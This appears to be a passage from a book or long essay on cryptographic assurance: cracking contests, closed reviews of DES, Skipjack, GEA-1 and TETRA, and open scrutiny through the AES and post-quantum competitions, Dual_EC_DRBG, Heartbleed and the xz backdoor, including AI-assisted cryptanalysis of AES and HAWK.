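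Schneier made an exception for the contests run by RSA Data Security. In January 1997 the company offered $10,000 for finding a key to the DES cipher (Baldwin 1997, *RSA Announces New "DES Challenge"*). It also posted 12 similar challenges for its own cipher, RC5, with keys from 40 to 128 bits in steps of eight. Both designs were public, and the company supplied solved examples so that entrants could test their software.

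These contests measured the effort needed for a known attack, trying every key. Each eight-bit increase in key length makes the search 256 times longer, so the length at which entrants stop succeeding shows roughly how much computation they can manage. Volunteers sharing their computers' idle time found the first DES key within five months. Volunteers won a second contest in early 1998 in 39 days, and that July the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine won a third in 56 hours. The machine cost $250,000 to build, so the $10,000 prize can hardly have been the reason for building it. Schneier thought the contests worked because researchers already wanted to do this kind of work.

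It also helped that the company stood to gain if somebody won, since it sold alternatives to DES and said openly that it wanted to show the need for better systems. The sponsor of an ordinary cracking contest has little reason to make the rules generous, because it gains if nobody wins.

Matt Blaze still had two complaints in *Better DES challenge update* (1997). Ordinary computers are poor at searching for keys, so the winners' effort overstated how hard the search would be for an enemy with special equipment, as the 56-hour result later confirmed. The company also could not prove that it had not leaked a hint to the winners, though Blaze did not suggest that it had.

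Blaze proposed a contest whose sponsor would not know the answer. The entrant had to find any DES key that turned a block of one repeated byte into another block of one repeated byte. There are 256 × 256 = 2¹⁶ such pairs of blocks. For each pair, the chance that some key turns the first block into the second is about 2⁵⁶/2⁶⁴, or 1 in 2⁸. About 256 solutions should therefore exist, but Blaze could have known one in advance only by searching the keys or breaking DES himself. He put up seven dollars, and within a week other people had raised the prize to $498.

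RSA Data Security's older contest, which began in 1991, concerned the RSA cipher, a separate invention from RC4 and RC5. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which here means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. The company published a list of such products and offered prizes for their factors. The prizes ended in 2007, but people have gone on using the list to measure progress:

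- In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a number of 250 digits, with about 2,700 core-years of computing, as Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, records. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.
- In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* gives the cost as about 4,900 days of work by graphics processors, worth some $414,000. Lu used a known algorithm, and AI programming agents helped him make it faster.

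An engineer can use such results to choose a key. RSA-260 has 862 bits, and Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that it is about as hard to break as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. NIST rates the common 2,048-bit RSA key at about 112 bits. That is 38 bits more, so breaking it by the same method would take around 275 billion times as much work.

The list also lets people prove they have succeeded without revealing their method. Lu first posted only a 130-digit factor, which anyone could check by division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke* explains, and he described his method six days later. Hobbs could not prove his success this way with the Bramah padlock, because even with the lock open, people could dispute how he had opened it.

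A factoring contest cannot detect attacks that avoid factoring. In September 2026 researchers demonstrated one against "textbook" RSA, which signs messages without first adding the usual formatting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, it reduces the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰ if the attacker can first send an enormous number of queries to a device that holds the key. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, adds that the attack forges signatures without recovering the key, and that the underlying research dates from 2007. The researchers forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key, although nobody has publicly factored the 1,024-bit number on the challenge list. Anyone who took that unsolved number as evidence that 1,024-bit signatures were safe would have been wrong about signatures made without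 the formatting.

To avoid defining success narrowly, Schneier's own company published the full specification of Twofish, a cipher he had helped design, and offered $10,000 for the best analysis of it, whether or not that analysis broke the cipher. Such a contest can show buyers how far the best attack got. But it still depends on good analysts choosing to take part, and Schneier thought they mostly chose targets because they were interesting or widely used.

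## Secret designs checked by chosen experts

A maker who won't publish a design can still show it to experts it chooses. This is the best argument for secrecy, because a few skilled people with the full specification may find more flaws than a public that never reads it, and they don't have to tell thieves what they found. Outsiders have since been able to check four ciphers that went through some kind of closed review. DES and Skipjack held up well, but GEA-1 and TETRA's TEA1 gave users much weaker encryption than their stated key lengths suggested.

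### The secret part of DES

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorised a payment, and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's cipher became the American standard, DES, in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, who had been on the design team, gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

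DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves of 32 bits and then produces new halves in 16 rounds:

mᵢ₊₁ = mᵢ₋₁ ⊕ f(kᵢ, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ₋₁ and mᵢ are the two latest halves, and kᵢ is a selection of 48 bits from the 56-bit key. The function f combines mᵢ with the key bits and passes the result through eight substitution boxes, or S-boxes, which are lookup tables that each turn six bits into four. Everything else in DES only moves bits around or combines them with ⊕, so without the S-boxes an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations.

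The security of DES depended on eight small tables, and IBM did not explain how it had chosen them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had advised the company. Many people suspected that the tables hid a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let anyone who knew of it read encrypted messages.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he chooses, and follows the difference through the rounds. The key bits enter each S-box through ⊕, so they cancel when he compares the two inputs, just as the Lorenz keystream cancelled at Bletchley Park.

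From the comparison, the attacker learns how the two inputs to an S-box differ, even though he knows neither input. He can then guess how the outputs will differ, because some output differences are more common than others. In the first S-box, for example, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and eight of them give outputs that differ by 0010. If all 16 output differences were equally common, only two pairs would give that difference.

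When the two ciphertexts differ in the way he predicted, he supposes that his guesses were right in every round and works back to some of the key bits. But this seldom happens. In the best pattern for the attacker, three neighbouring S-boxes receive different inputs in every second round, and all three must still give identical outputs. The chance of that is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192,

or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found ways around some of the rounds, so the pattern has to hold for only twelve of them, which means six times in a row. The chance is then (35/8192)⁶, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and the attack needs roughly that many chosen messages. A machine that encrypted ten megabytes a second would take more than four years to process them.

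Coppersmith revealed that IBM had known of the attack by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. One of the team's rules was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, a limit the example above reaches. Under another rule, inputs that differ in one bit had to give outputs that differ in at least two, which forces the attacker to predict the behaviour of more S-boxes in other rounds. The team also arranged the boxes to make the three-box pattern as unlikely as they could.

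After discussions with the NSA, IBM withheld these rules because they would have revealed the attack, which was powerful against many other ciphers. Coppersmith was defending his own work and admitted to strong opinions about it, but anyone can check the published tables against the rules. Researchers at Stanford had worked out several of the rules from the tables by 1976.

The secrecy harmed people who used other ciphers. The designers of FEAL, the Japanese cipher whose prize nobody claimed, could not have learned of the attack from anything in print. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, when he used it to attack FEAL.

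### What the designers missed

IBM's closed team was about 15 years ahead of the public on differential cryptanalysis. It did less well against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. The attack uses sums of input and output bits that equal 0 noticeably more or less than half the time. Coppersmith described a stricter rule for the S-boxes that would have given better protection, but, as far as he could remember, the team had not used it.

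The table compares the attacks. The figure for linear cryptanalysis comes from the encyclopaedia article *Data Encryption Standard*.

| Attack on DES | What the attacker must obtain | Amount of data | Computation on his own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential | Encryptions of messages he has chosen | 2⁴⁷·², or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ blocks | Small by comparison with key search |
| Linear | Any messages with their encryptions | 2⁴³, or 8.8 × 10¹² blocks | 2³⁹ to 2⁴³ steps |
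| Key search | A message with its encryption | A block or two | Up to 2⁵⁶, or 7.2 × 10¹⁶ trials |

Key search needs the most computation, but it was the attack that made DES unsafe in practice. An attacker can buy more computers, but he can hardly persuade a bank to encrypt trillions of messages for him. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 search machine exploited a weakness that had been visible since DES was published. According to the same encyclopaedia article, the government consulted the NSA and then chose a version that was stronger against differential cryptanalysis but weaker against key search. People were wrong to suspect the S-boxes, but they had some reason to distrust the NSA's advice.

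### Five experts examine Skipjack

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but still let the police listen in. Each chip would have a unique key, and two escrow agents would each hold half of it. Each call would begin with a law enforcement access field, or LEAF, containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authority could get both halves of the chip's key from the agents and decrypt the call. The chip's cipher was Skipjack, a secret NSA design with an 80-bit key.

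To answer doubts about Skipjack, a cipher the public could not inspect, the government invited eleven outside experts to examine it and report publicly. Six declined. The other five reported their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). Skipjack's designer gave them a complete description of the cipher, with the reason for each feature. They met for three days in June and three in July, worked separately in between, and finished their report on 28 July.

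Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, which NSA staff helped to program, and checked whether Skipjack was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis. Stephen Kent compared Skipjack with secret NSA ciphers he already knew. Walter Tuchman, a former member of the DES team, studied how well the chips resisted reverse engineering. The five reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they concentrated on how the NSA had evaluated the cipher. The agency had assigned dozens of people to try to break it, many of them for at least a year.

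The panel concluded that in the next 30 to 40 years nobody was likely to break Skipjack by trying every key, and that there was no significant risk of a quicker attack. It also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy, because the panel had assumed throughout that the attacker knew the algorithm. The government wanted the algorithm kept secret because a manufacturer who had it could build compatible devices without a working LEAF, and because the design used techniques from ciphers that protected classified information.

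An anonymous critic had already objected to the panel in June, in *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm* on the Interesting People mailing list. He asked whether any of its members were cryptanalysts, since "it takes a cryptanalyst to think dirty". The objection was fair, because five people could not do much original cryptanalysis in five weeks, so most of the evidence for Skipjack's strength came from the agency that had designed it. David Maher, a panel member, was also working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip.

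### Was the panel right?

The panel's second and third conclusions have held up well. Within months of Skipjack's declassification in 1998, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov attacked a version with 31 of its 32 rounds. They looked for differences that could never occur and discarded any key that implied one. Their attack was only slightly faster than trying every key. One round is a thin safety margin, but the attack did not work on the full cipher, and publishing the design did not break Skipjack.

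The panel's conclusion about key search was more generous. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES. The panel assumed that the price of computing would halve every 18 months, so it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993. A rich attacker could afford to break it sooner. At the price of the 1998 machine, searching all of Skipjack's keys in the time that machine needed for all of DES's would have cost 2²⁴ × $250,000, or about $4.2 trillion. If prices had then halved every 18 months, the cost would have fallen to about $10 million by 2026, which many governments could afford.

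In 1994 Matt Blaze found a more immediate problem, a flaw in the escrow system, which lay outside the review. A receiving chip refused to decrypt a call unless the LEAF passed a 16-bit check. Blaze saw that a user could feed made-up LEAFs to his own chip until one passed, which would take about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tries on average. The user could then send that LEAF with his call and still have Skipjack's full protection, while the police recovered nothing useful.

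The flaw defeated the government's purpose in proposing Clipper, which was to give the police access, but it did not make anyone's calls easier to read. NSA staff had briefed the panel on the LEAF, but parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so the panel put off judging the whole system until a final report, and said so. Anyone who took its approval of Skipjack as approval of Clipper would still have been badly mistaken.

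### GEA-1

GEA-1 protected data that mobile phones sent over second-generation networks, such as emails and web pages. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage* (1998) describes how SAGE, a group of ETSI's experts, designed and checked the cipher. Six organisations took part, divided into a design team and an evaluation team. They budgeted 429 working days, about 150 of them for evaluation. That is more evaluation time than the five Skipjack reviewers could have spent between their first meeting and their report, even if all of them had worked every weekday.

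The evaluators analysed GEA-1's mathematics and ran eleven named statistical tests on its output, all of which it passed. Every member of SAGE then declared that the cipher gave "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping" in its operational context. SAGE kept the evaluation report to itself, and let four manufacturers assess a design of similar speed and complexity but not GEA-1.

More than twenty years later, an anonymous source gave GEA-1 to Christof Beierle and colleagues, who found it far weaker than a cipher with a 64-bit key should be. Ruhr-Universität Bochum announced the result in *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021). GEA-1 has three registers, of 31, 32 and 33 bits, and combines their outputs with XOR to make the keystream. The first and third registers together have 2⁶⁴ possible states, but the procedure that loads the key can start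 them in only 2⁴⁰ of these.

An attacker who knows 65 bits of keystream can exploit this by first making a table of what the second register produces from each of its 2³² starting states. For each of the 2⁴⁰ joint states of the other two registers, he then calculates what the second would have had to produce and looks for it in the table. This takes about 1.1 trillion steps, whereas trying every 64-bit key would take some 17 million times as many. The original attack needed about 44 gigabytes of memory. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, reduced that to four megabytes and recovered keys on a laptop in an average of two and a half hours.

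Statistical tests were unlikely to catch this weakness, because the output can look random from every state that the procedure allows. To find it, the evaluators would have had to count the states. Nobody outside could read their report, and users would have received the same assurance whether the evaluators counted the states or missed the most important fact about the cipher.

The weakness was almost certainly deliberate. Beierle compared the odds of its arising by chance to those of getting six correct numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, about 1 in 200 trillion. According to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*, ETSI did not deny it, and a spokesperson said the institute had followed export rules that limited GEA-1's strength. France reportedly banned anything above 40 bits at the time, which matches the strength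 the researchers found.

ETSI's 1998 report listed exportability as a design requirement and called for as much strength as that requirement allowed. An expert might have guessed from this that the cipher was weak. But the only figure in the report that looked like a measure of strength was the 64-bit key length.

Beierle's team found no sign of deliberate weakening in GEA-2, the successor to GEA-1, but an attacker with 12,800 bits of keystream could still break it in about 2⁴⁵ steps. The closed process therefore seems to have produced a cipher well below its nominal strength even when nobody was trying to weaken it.

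Both ciphers were also hard to phase out. ETSI barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but in 2021 the researchers still found it in current Android phones and iPhones. They judged the remaining danger small, because most traffic had moved to newer networks and carried a second layer of encryption.

### TEA1 and its defenders

SAGE also designed the original TETRA ciphers. Brian Murgatroyd, the chair of ETSI's TETRA committee, told Zetter that some of SAGE's members at the time came from governments. The project that had ordered the ciphers did not know that TEA1 cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits until SAGE delivered the cipher. An ETSI spokeswoman said the radio makers knew and could have advised their customers. But a maker had little reason to tell a pipeline company that its radios were weak when export rules might stop the company from buying better ones.

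ETSI's main defence was the same as for GEA-1. In July 2023 it stated that it had specified TETRA's security with national security agencies, and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. This may well explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why buyers had to believe they were getting 80 bits, since ETSI could have disclosed the effective key length while keeping the algorithm secret. Zetter put this point to Murgatroyd, who agreed that a private algorithm made it difficult for customers to judge their own security.

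His other defence, that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, is hard to accept. The Skipjack panel measured about 89,000 encryptions a second on one processor of a 1993 supercomputer. At that speed, the processor could have tried all 2³² keys in about 13 hours. At the rate the 1998 machine searched DES keys, trying every TEA1 key would have taken about a twentieth of a second.

The secrecy probably did little to stop the most capable attackers. Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), which exposed TEA1, argues that such attackers were likely to have the specifications already, either from manufacturers in their own countries or by theft. If so, these attackers knew about the short key when many users did not.

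Another TETRA cipher, TEA3, had an S-box that looked suspicious. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers about it, who told him it did not weaken the cipher. Zetter objected that they would say so whether or not it was true. She then asked Gregor Leander, who had helped break GEA-1. He thought the S-box was very poorly made but could not see how anyone would exploit it. His answer agreed with the government's, but it is better evidence because he had no stake in TETRA and could have published an attack.

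### ETSI publishes the ciphers

When Murgatroyd spoke to Zetter in 2023, ETSI was also keeping secret three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7. He said that governments had strongly recommended secrecy and that ETSI's board had accepted this on national security grounds. He conceded that ETSI could publish the ciphers on its own authority, but said he didn't know why it didn't.

That October his committee agreed unanimously to publish all seven. ETSI quoted him as saying that the institute was now open to independent academic review. Critical Comms' *ETSI agrees to release TETRA algorithms to the public domain* reports that ETSI's reasons included the standard argument that scrutiny can uncover flaws before a cipher comes into wide use. Publication came a quarter of a century too late to do this for TEA1. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a study that publication made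 possible, points out that ETSI acted only after the reverse engineering.

Once researchers had extracted the older ciphers, ETSI had little to gain by keeping them secret. This does not explain why it also changed its mind about the new ones, which no outsider had examined. The national security case for keeping those secret may never have been very strong, since ETSI abandoned it within months of public criticism.

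In 2023 Murgatroyd recommended that users who needed high security add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects a message all the way from one radio to another. Two years later the same researchers reported on one of these systems. According to the news report that Schneier quoted, it started with a 128-bit key but shortened it to 56 bits, the length of a DES key, before encrypting. Some users who bought a second layer to make up for weak encryption may therefore not have known that its key was shortened too.

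The researchers thought the shortened key affected only some users, depending on which country the maker had built the radios for. They also found that an attacker could insert false voice messages or replay old ones. According to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, they thought this second problem affected everyone who uses the scheme, because it lies in the design of the protocol.

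### What makes a private review trustworthy

Time, independence, scope and freedom to report might explain why some of these reviews served users better than others. Time explains the least. GEA-1's evaluators were specialists and had more time than the Skipjack panel. More time gives reviewers a better chance of finding an accidental flaw, but it does not protect users from a deliberate flaw that the reviewers have agreed to.

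Independence matters more, and a buyer judging it should ask who employs the reviewers and whether anyone with power over them gains if the design is weak. The Skipjack panel depended heavily on the NSA, but the government had little need for a weakness in the cipher because it expected to read Clipper calls through the escrow agents. IBM's team was checking its own work, but IBM had nothing to gain from a weak cipher. For GEA-1, the members of SAGE had to satisfy six national authorities that the cipher was exportable, which meant that it could not be too strong.

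The scope of a review is easier to check. The Skipjack panel named the attacks it had considered, assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm, and listed the parts of the system it had not yet judged. SAGE called GEA-1 "adequate" without stating against whom or for how long. Asking how many steps the best known attack takes, given the full specification, would have exposed the difference. A truthful answer would have been about 2⁴⁰ for GEA-1 and 2³² for TEA1.

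Reviewers must also be free to publish a bad verdict. If they can speak only when they approve, or only through the maker, their approval is little better evidence than the absence of reported attacks. The same is true of private audits of AI developers. The maker can still keep the design secret. The Skipjack panel had a mandate to report its conclusions publicly, whatever they were, and the algorithm stayed classified for another five years.

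## When publishing a design leads to real scrutiny

ETSI published the TETRA protocol in the 1990s, yet flaws in it apparently went unnoticed for a quarter of a century. Publishing a design only allows people to examine it. Doing so takes skilled people weeks or months, and they need a reason to spend that time on one design rather than another. NIST gave them a reason in 1997, when it started a competition to find a successor to DES. Many of the entrants were also the people best able to break the entries.

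### How the AES competition worked

NIST invited comments and held a public workshop on its criteria for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) before it called for entries in September 1997. It wanted a fully disclosed cipher that anyone in the world could use without paying royalties. Every entry had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, which made the ciphers easier to compare. NIST accepted fifteen entries from twelve countries (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*).

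An entrant who broke a rival's cipher gained a publication and had one fewer competitor. At the first conference, in August 1998, six cryptographers, four of whom had their own entries, worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, soon after its presentation. Vincent Rijmen, a co-designer of the entry Rijndael, worked with Lars Knudsen of the Serpent team to attack LOKI97, an Australian cipher.

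In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five ciphers, so attackers had fewer targets and could spend longer on each. The next conference drew 37 papers, and NIST received and put online 136 sets of comments on the finalists. The designers of Twofish and several colleagues attacked a version of Rijndael with seven of its ten rounds, although the attack was impractical.

NIST considered scoring each finalist numerically but dropped the idea because people could not agree on how to weight the criteria. Instead, it published its reasons in words. It found that all five finalists had adequate security and no known attacks, and it preferred Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. Anyone who disagreed could go back to the same papers. NIST announced its choice in October 2000 and issued the final standard in November 2001.

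A buyer today can see how far attackers have got since then. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found by the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its kind. It still reaches only seven of the ten rounds and requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The best published attack on all ten rounds is about four times faster than trying every key. After 26 years of work on the 128-bit version, cryptanalysts have made almost no progress against the full cipher. That record is much better evidence than an absence of reported attacks, because it shows that capable people kept trying and where they got stuck.

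The competition did overlook that, on ordinary processors, the timing of a program's table lookups can leak information. NIST had accepted in its evaluation that it would not, but by 2005 researchers had recovered AES keys by timing the software. The entrants had concentrated on the mathematics, where the evidence for AES's security is strongest.

### Early breaks among the post-quantum designs

NIST's competition for encryption and signatures that resist quantum computers was harder to judge, because much of the mathematics was newer and there were 69 designs to read. NIST posted them shortly before Christmas 2017. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that cryptanalysts had attacked eight of them by the end of that year. Bernstein later counted 21 designs broken in the first round and 12 more by November 2023.

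Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the original 69 since then, but a second competition has added to the record. NIST wanted more kinds of digital signature, which let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It posted 40 candidates on 17 July 2023. Twelve days later, Suhl (2023), in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported a working forgery against one of them, EHTv3, that took about 122 hours on one processor core. NIST kept 14 candidates in October 2024 and nine in May 2026, though it dropped some of the others for reasons other than attacks. By October 2026, NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* listed one of the nine, HAWK, as withdrawn.

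The early breaks are the easiest part of the record to defend, because outsiders found the designers' mistakes within weeks, before any customer had bought anything. The late breaks are more troubling because the designs already had a reputation by then.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and NIST made it one of three signature finalists in 2020. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations, and part of its private key is a hidden set of points at which they all equal zero. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), Ward Beullens showed that an attacker who picks a random starting vector has about a one in 16 chance of reducing the search for such a point to a much smaller set of equations, and can pick another vector if the first fails. On an ordinary laptop, the attack found the private key for the smallest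 version in the second-round submission in 53 hours on average.

SIKE was broken five months later. It was based on SIDH, a method published in 2011 that lets two people agree on a key over an open line. Each person takes a secret path of small steps from one elliptic curve to another and publishes the curve where the path ends. Each must also publish where the path sends certain points, called torsion points, because the other person needs that information to finish the calculation.

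Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven found that these extra points revealed the path. They used a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 to test whether a guess about part of the path was right. In the smallest version of SIKE, the path they attacked has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are roughly 3¹³⁷ possible paths. But an attacker who can check the steps as he goes needs only a few hundred tests.

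Castryck and Decru (2022) put their program online with their paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. Doge Protocol (2022) reported in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, posted to NIST's forum on 30 July, that the program broke the first version of SIKE in 62 minutes on one core. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking an even smaller version, and Sutherland (2022) reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the program broke it in less than five minutes. The largest version took only about 20 hours to break.

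There had been some warning. In a 2023 talk, Castryck and Decru listed earlier attacks on special cases of SIDH, including one that worked against unusual parameters. The internet company Cloudflare points out that cryptographers already had doubts about the torsion points, and that such doubts led NIST to defer SIKE instead of standardising it. The published partial attacks were useful to NIST before anyone had a complete attack.

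### HAWK

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. According to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), many cryptographers saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, a signature scheme that NIST had already chosen. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), one of whom helped design the scheme, proved in *HAWK* that an attacker could halve its security in bits if they knew a nontrivial symmetry of the key's lattice, a way of mapping the grid onto itself. Their proof left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry.

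In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack cuts the work of finding a HAWK-512 key by a factor of about 4.4 trillion, from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many for any computer. They also recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant for practice, in a few hours on one server.

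Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and the public on 28 July. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). They could have restored its strength by doubling the key size, but HAWK was attractive mainly because it was compact.

### Two readings of the late breaks

Supporters of open competitions can point out that none of these designs had become a standard. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web connections, but they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. The competition gave strangers a reason to attack the designs before customers depended on them. Open publication also attracts people with skills that an organiser would not think to look for. A committee choosing private reviewers for SIKE in 2017 would have had little reason to ask for somebody who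 knew Kani's theorem.

SIKE's underlying method had been public for 11 years when it was broken, and Rainbow for 17. HAWK had been public for about four years and had passed two rounds of expert review. An engineer who chose Rainbow in 2021 because it was old, public and a finalist would have been following sensible advice. NIST might have chosen Rainbow too if it had picked its winners a year earlier.

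A competition is a good way to find flaws, and better than keeping the same designs unpublished, but surviving for a given number of years does not prove that a design is sound. A buyer should also ask what attackers achieved in those years. Attacks on 128-bit AES have become faster, but they still reach only seven of its ten rounds, as they did in 2000, which is reassuring. With SIKE, researchers were still finding new uses for the torsion points, and a cautious buyer could have treated that as a reason to wait or to add a second layer of protection. Nobody has found a practical attack on any of the schemes that NIST has chosen from the original 69, so NIST's caution seems to have helped, but the oldest of those standards dates only from 2024.

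### Dual_EC_DRBG and constants nobody could check

In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that programs use to make keys. The National Security Agency had promoted the method. The standard included the full algorithm and two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Nobody explained how these constants were chosen.

At each step the generator uses a secret number r to calculate two new points. It outputs most of one coordinate of rQ as random bits, and takes its next secret number from rP. Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

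d × (rQ) = r × (dQ) = rP.

Anyone who knows d can therefore turn an output into the generator's next secret and predict all later outputs. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities in moments.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this in a short talk in August 2007. Calculating d from P and Q is a problem that elliptic-curve cryptography assumes to be too hard, but whoever supplied the constants could have chosen Q and d first and calculated P from them. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone knew d. People who suspected the S-boxes of DES could at least test the tables against known attacks, but no test of the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG could have shown whether the NSA knew d.

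A designer can avoid this suspicion by deriving the constants from a public procedure that leaves no room for choice. NIST could also have dropped the generator in 2007, since it was slower than the alternatives in the same standard and its output was less trusted. NIST advised people to stop using the generator only after newspapers reported in September 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. It removed the generator from its recommendations in 2014.

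Readers described the danger within about a year of publication, but they could not fix the standard themselves. The delay had consequences for Juniper Networks, which used the generator in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2012 unknown intruders replaced that value, and the company did not discover the change until 2015.

### Heartbleed, which anyone could have read

Heartbleed was an ordinary programming mistake in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. One computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back to check that the connection still worked. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned that byte followed by whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords or the site's private key.

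The faulty code was released in March 2012. A Google engineer and a Finnish security firm found the flaw independently, and the public learned of it in April 2014. The code had been public all along, and the fix was a simple length check. Any competent programmer who read the relevant lines to see whether they checked the length could have noticed the mistake.

Hardly anyone had a reason to check OpenSSL's code. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, though companies worth billions relied on it. An unpaid auditor could expect little credit if he found no flaw, and each company could hope that another would do the work. After the Heartbleed bug, several large technology companies began to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects. This funding increased scrutiny more than leaving the code public for another two years would have.

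Repair also took longer than one might expect from such a small correction. Site owners had to install the new version, replace any private key that might have leaked, and cancel the old certificate, but many did only part of this.

### The xz back door

Open development lets strangers contribute code as well as read it, and the attack on xz exploited this. Xz is a compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and could issue new releases.

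In February 2024 one of those releases contained a back door. On some systems it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote login program without a password. Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as damaged files for testing the compressor. The instruction that activated it was in the package that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the public repository where programmers normally read the code, so even someone who read the repository carefully would have missed it.

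Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. Distributors quickly withdrew the affected versions, before most had reached ordinary users.

Freund found the xz backdoor while measuring the speed of a database, not auditing xz, so it is hard to call the discovery a success for public review. But he could trace the problem to its cause because he had the source code and the tools to take the program apart, and he did not need permission to publish. In a closed product, he might have reported slow logins to a help desk. A company can also have an employee like Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor. The particular weakness here was that one tired volunteer had to decide whom to trust with a program that millions of machines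 used.

### What useful publication requires

Skilled readers are scarce even in a competition. Lequesne and Tillich (*OFFICIAL COMMENT*, February 2018) published an attack on Edon-K, one of the competition's original 69 designs. Its designer, Danilo Gligoroski, congratulated them and withdrew it. He could have proposed a repair, but he thought people should turn to good submissions that had not yet received much attention.

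A strong reputation can also discourage attackers. Anthropic reports that Claude's first attempts on AES ended early, and that its output described improvement as impossible and AES as the most-studied cipher of its type. A researcher had to prompt the model several times to look for new ideas. Human cryptanalysts who choose their own topics may well avoid famous designs for the same reason. If so, the scarcity of published attacks on these designs is partly due to a lack of attempts.

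A reward can be money, a publication or an advantage over a rival. Beullens, who broke Rainbow, belongs to the teams behind three of the eight remaining signature candidates, so he and the designers of competing schemes have a reason to study each other's work. The maker of a door lock or an office program seldom has such rivals, so it may have to pay reviewers and promise that they can publish.

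The specification has to be clear enough for a reader to show that a claim about it is false. HAWK's designers stated how many operations an attack should take, so anyone could tell when somebody had found a cheaper one. SAGE had said only that GEA-1 was "adequate". Clear claims also help people to reject mistaken attacks, which use up the same experts' time:

- In May 2026 a paper claimed to break several lattice schemes, including the standard ML-KEM. Two experts found fatal errors, as *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports. One was that the object under attack did not depend on the secret key at all.
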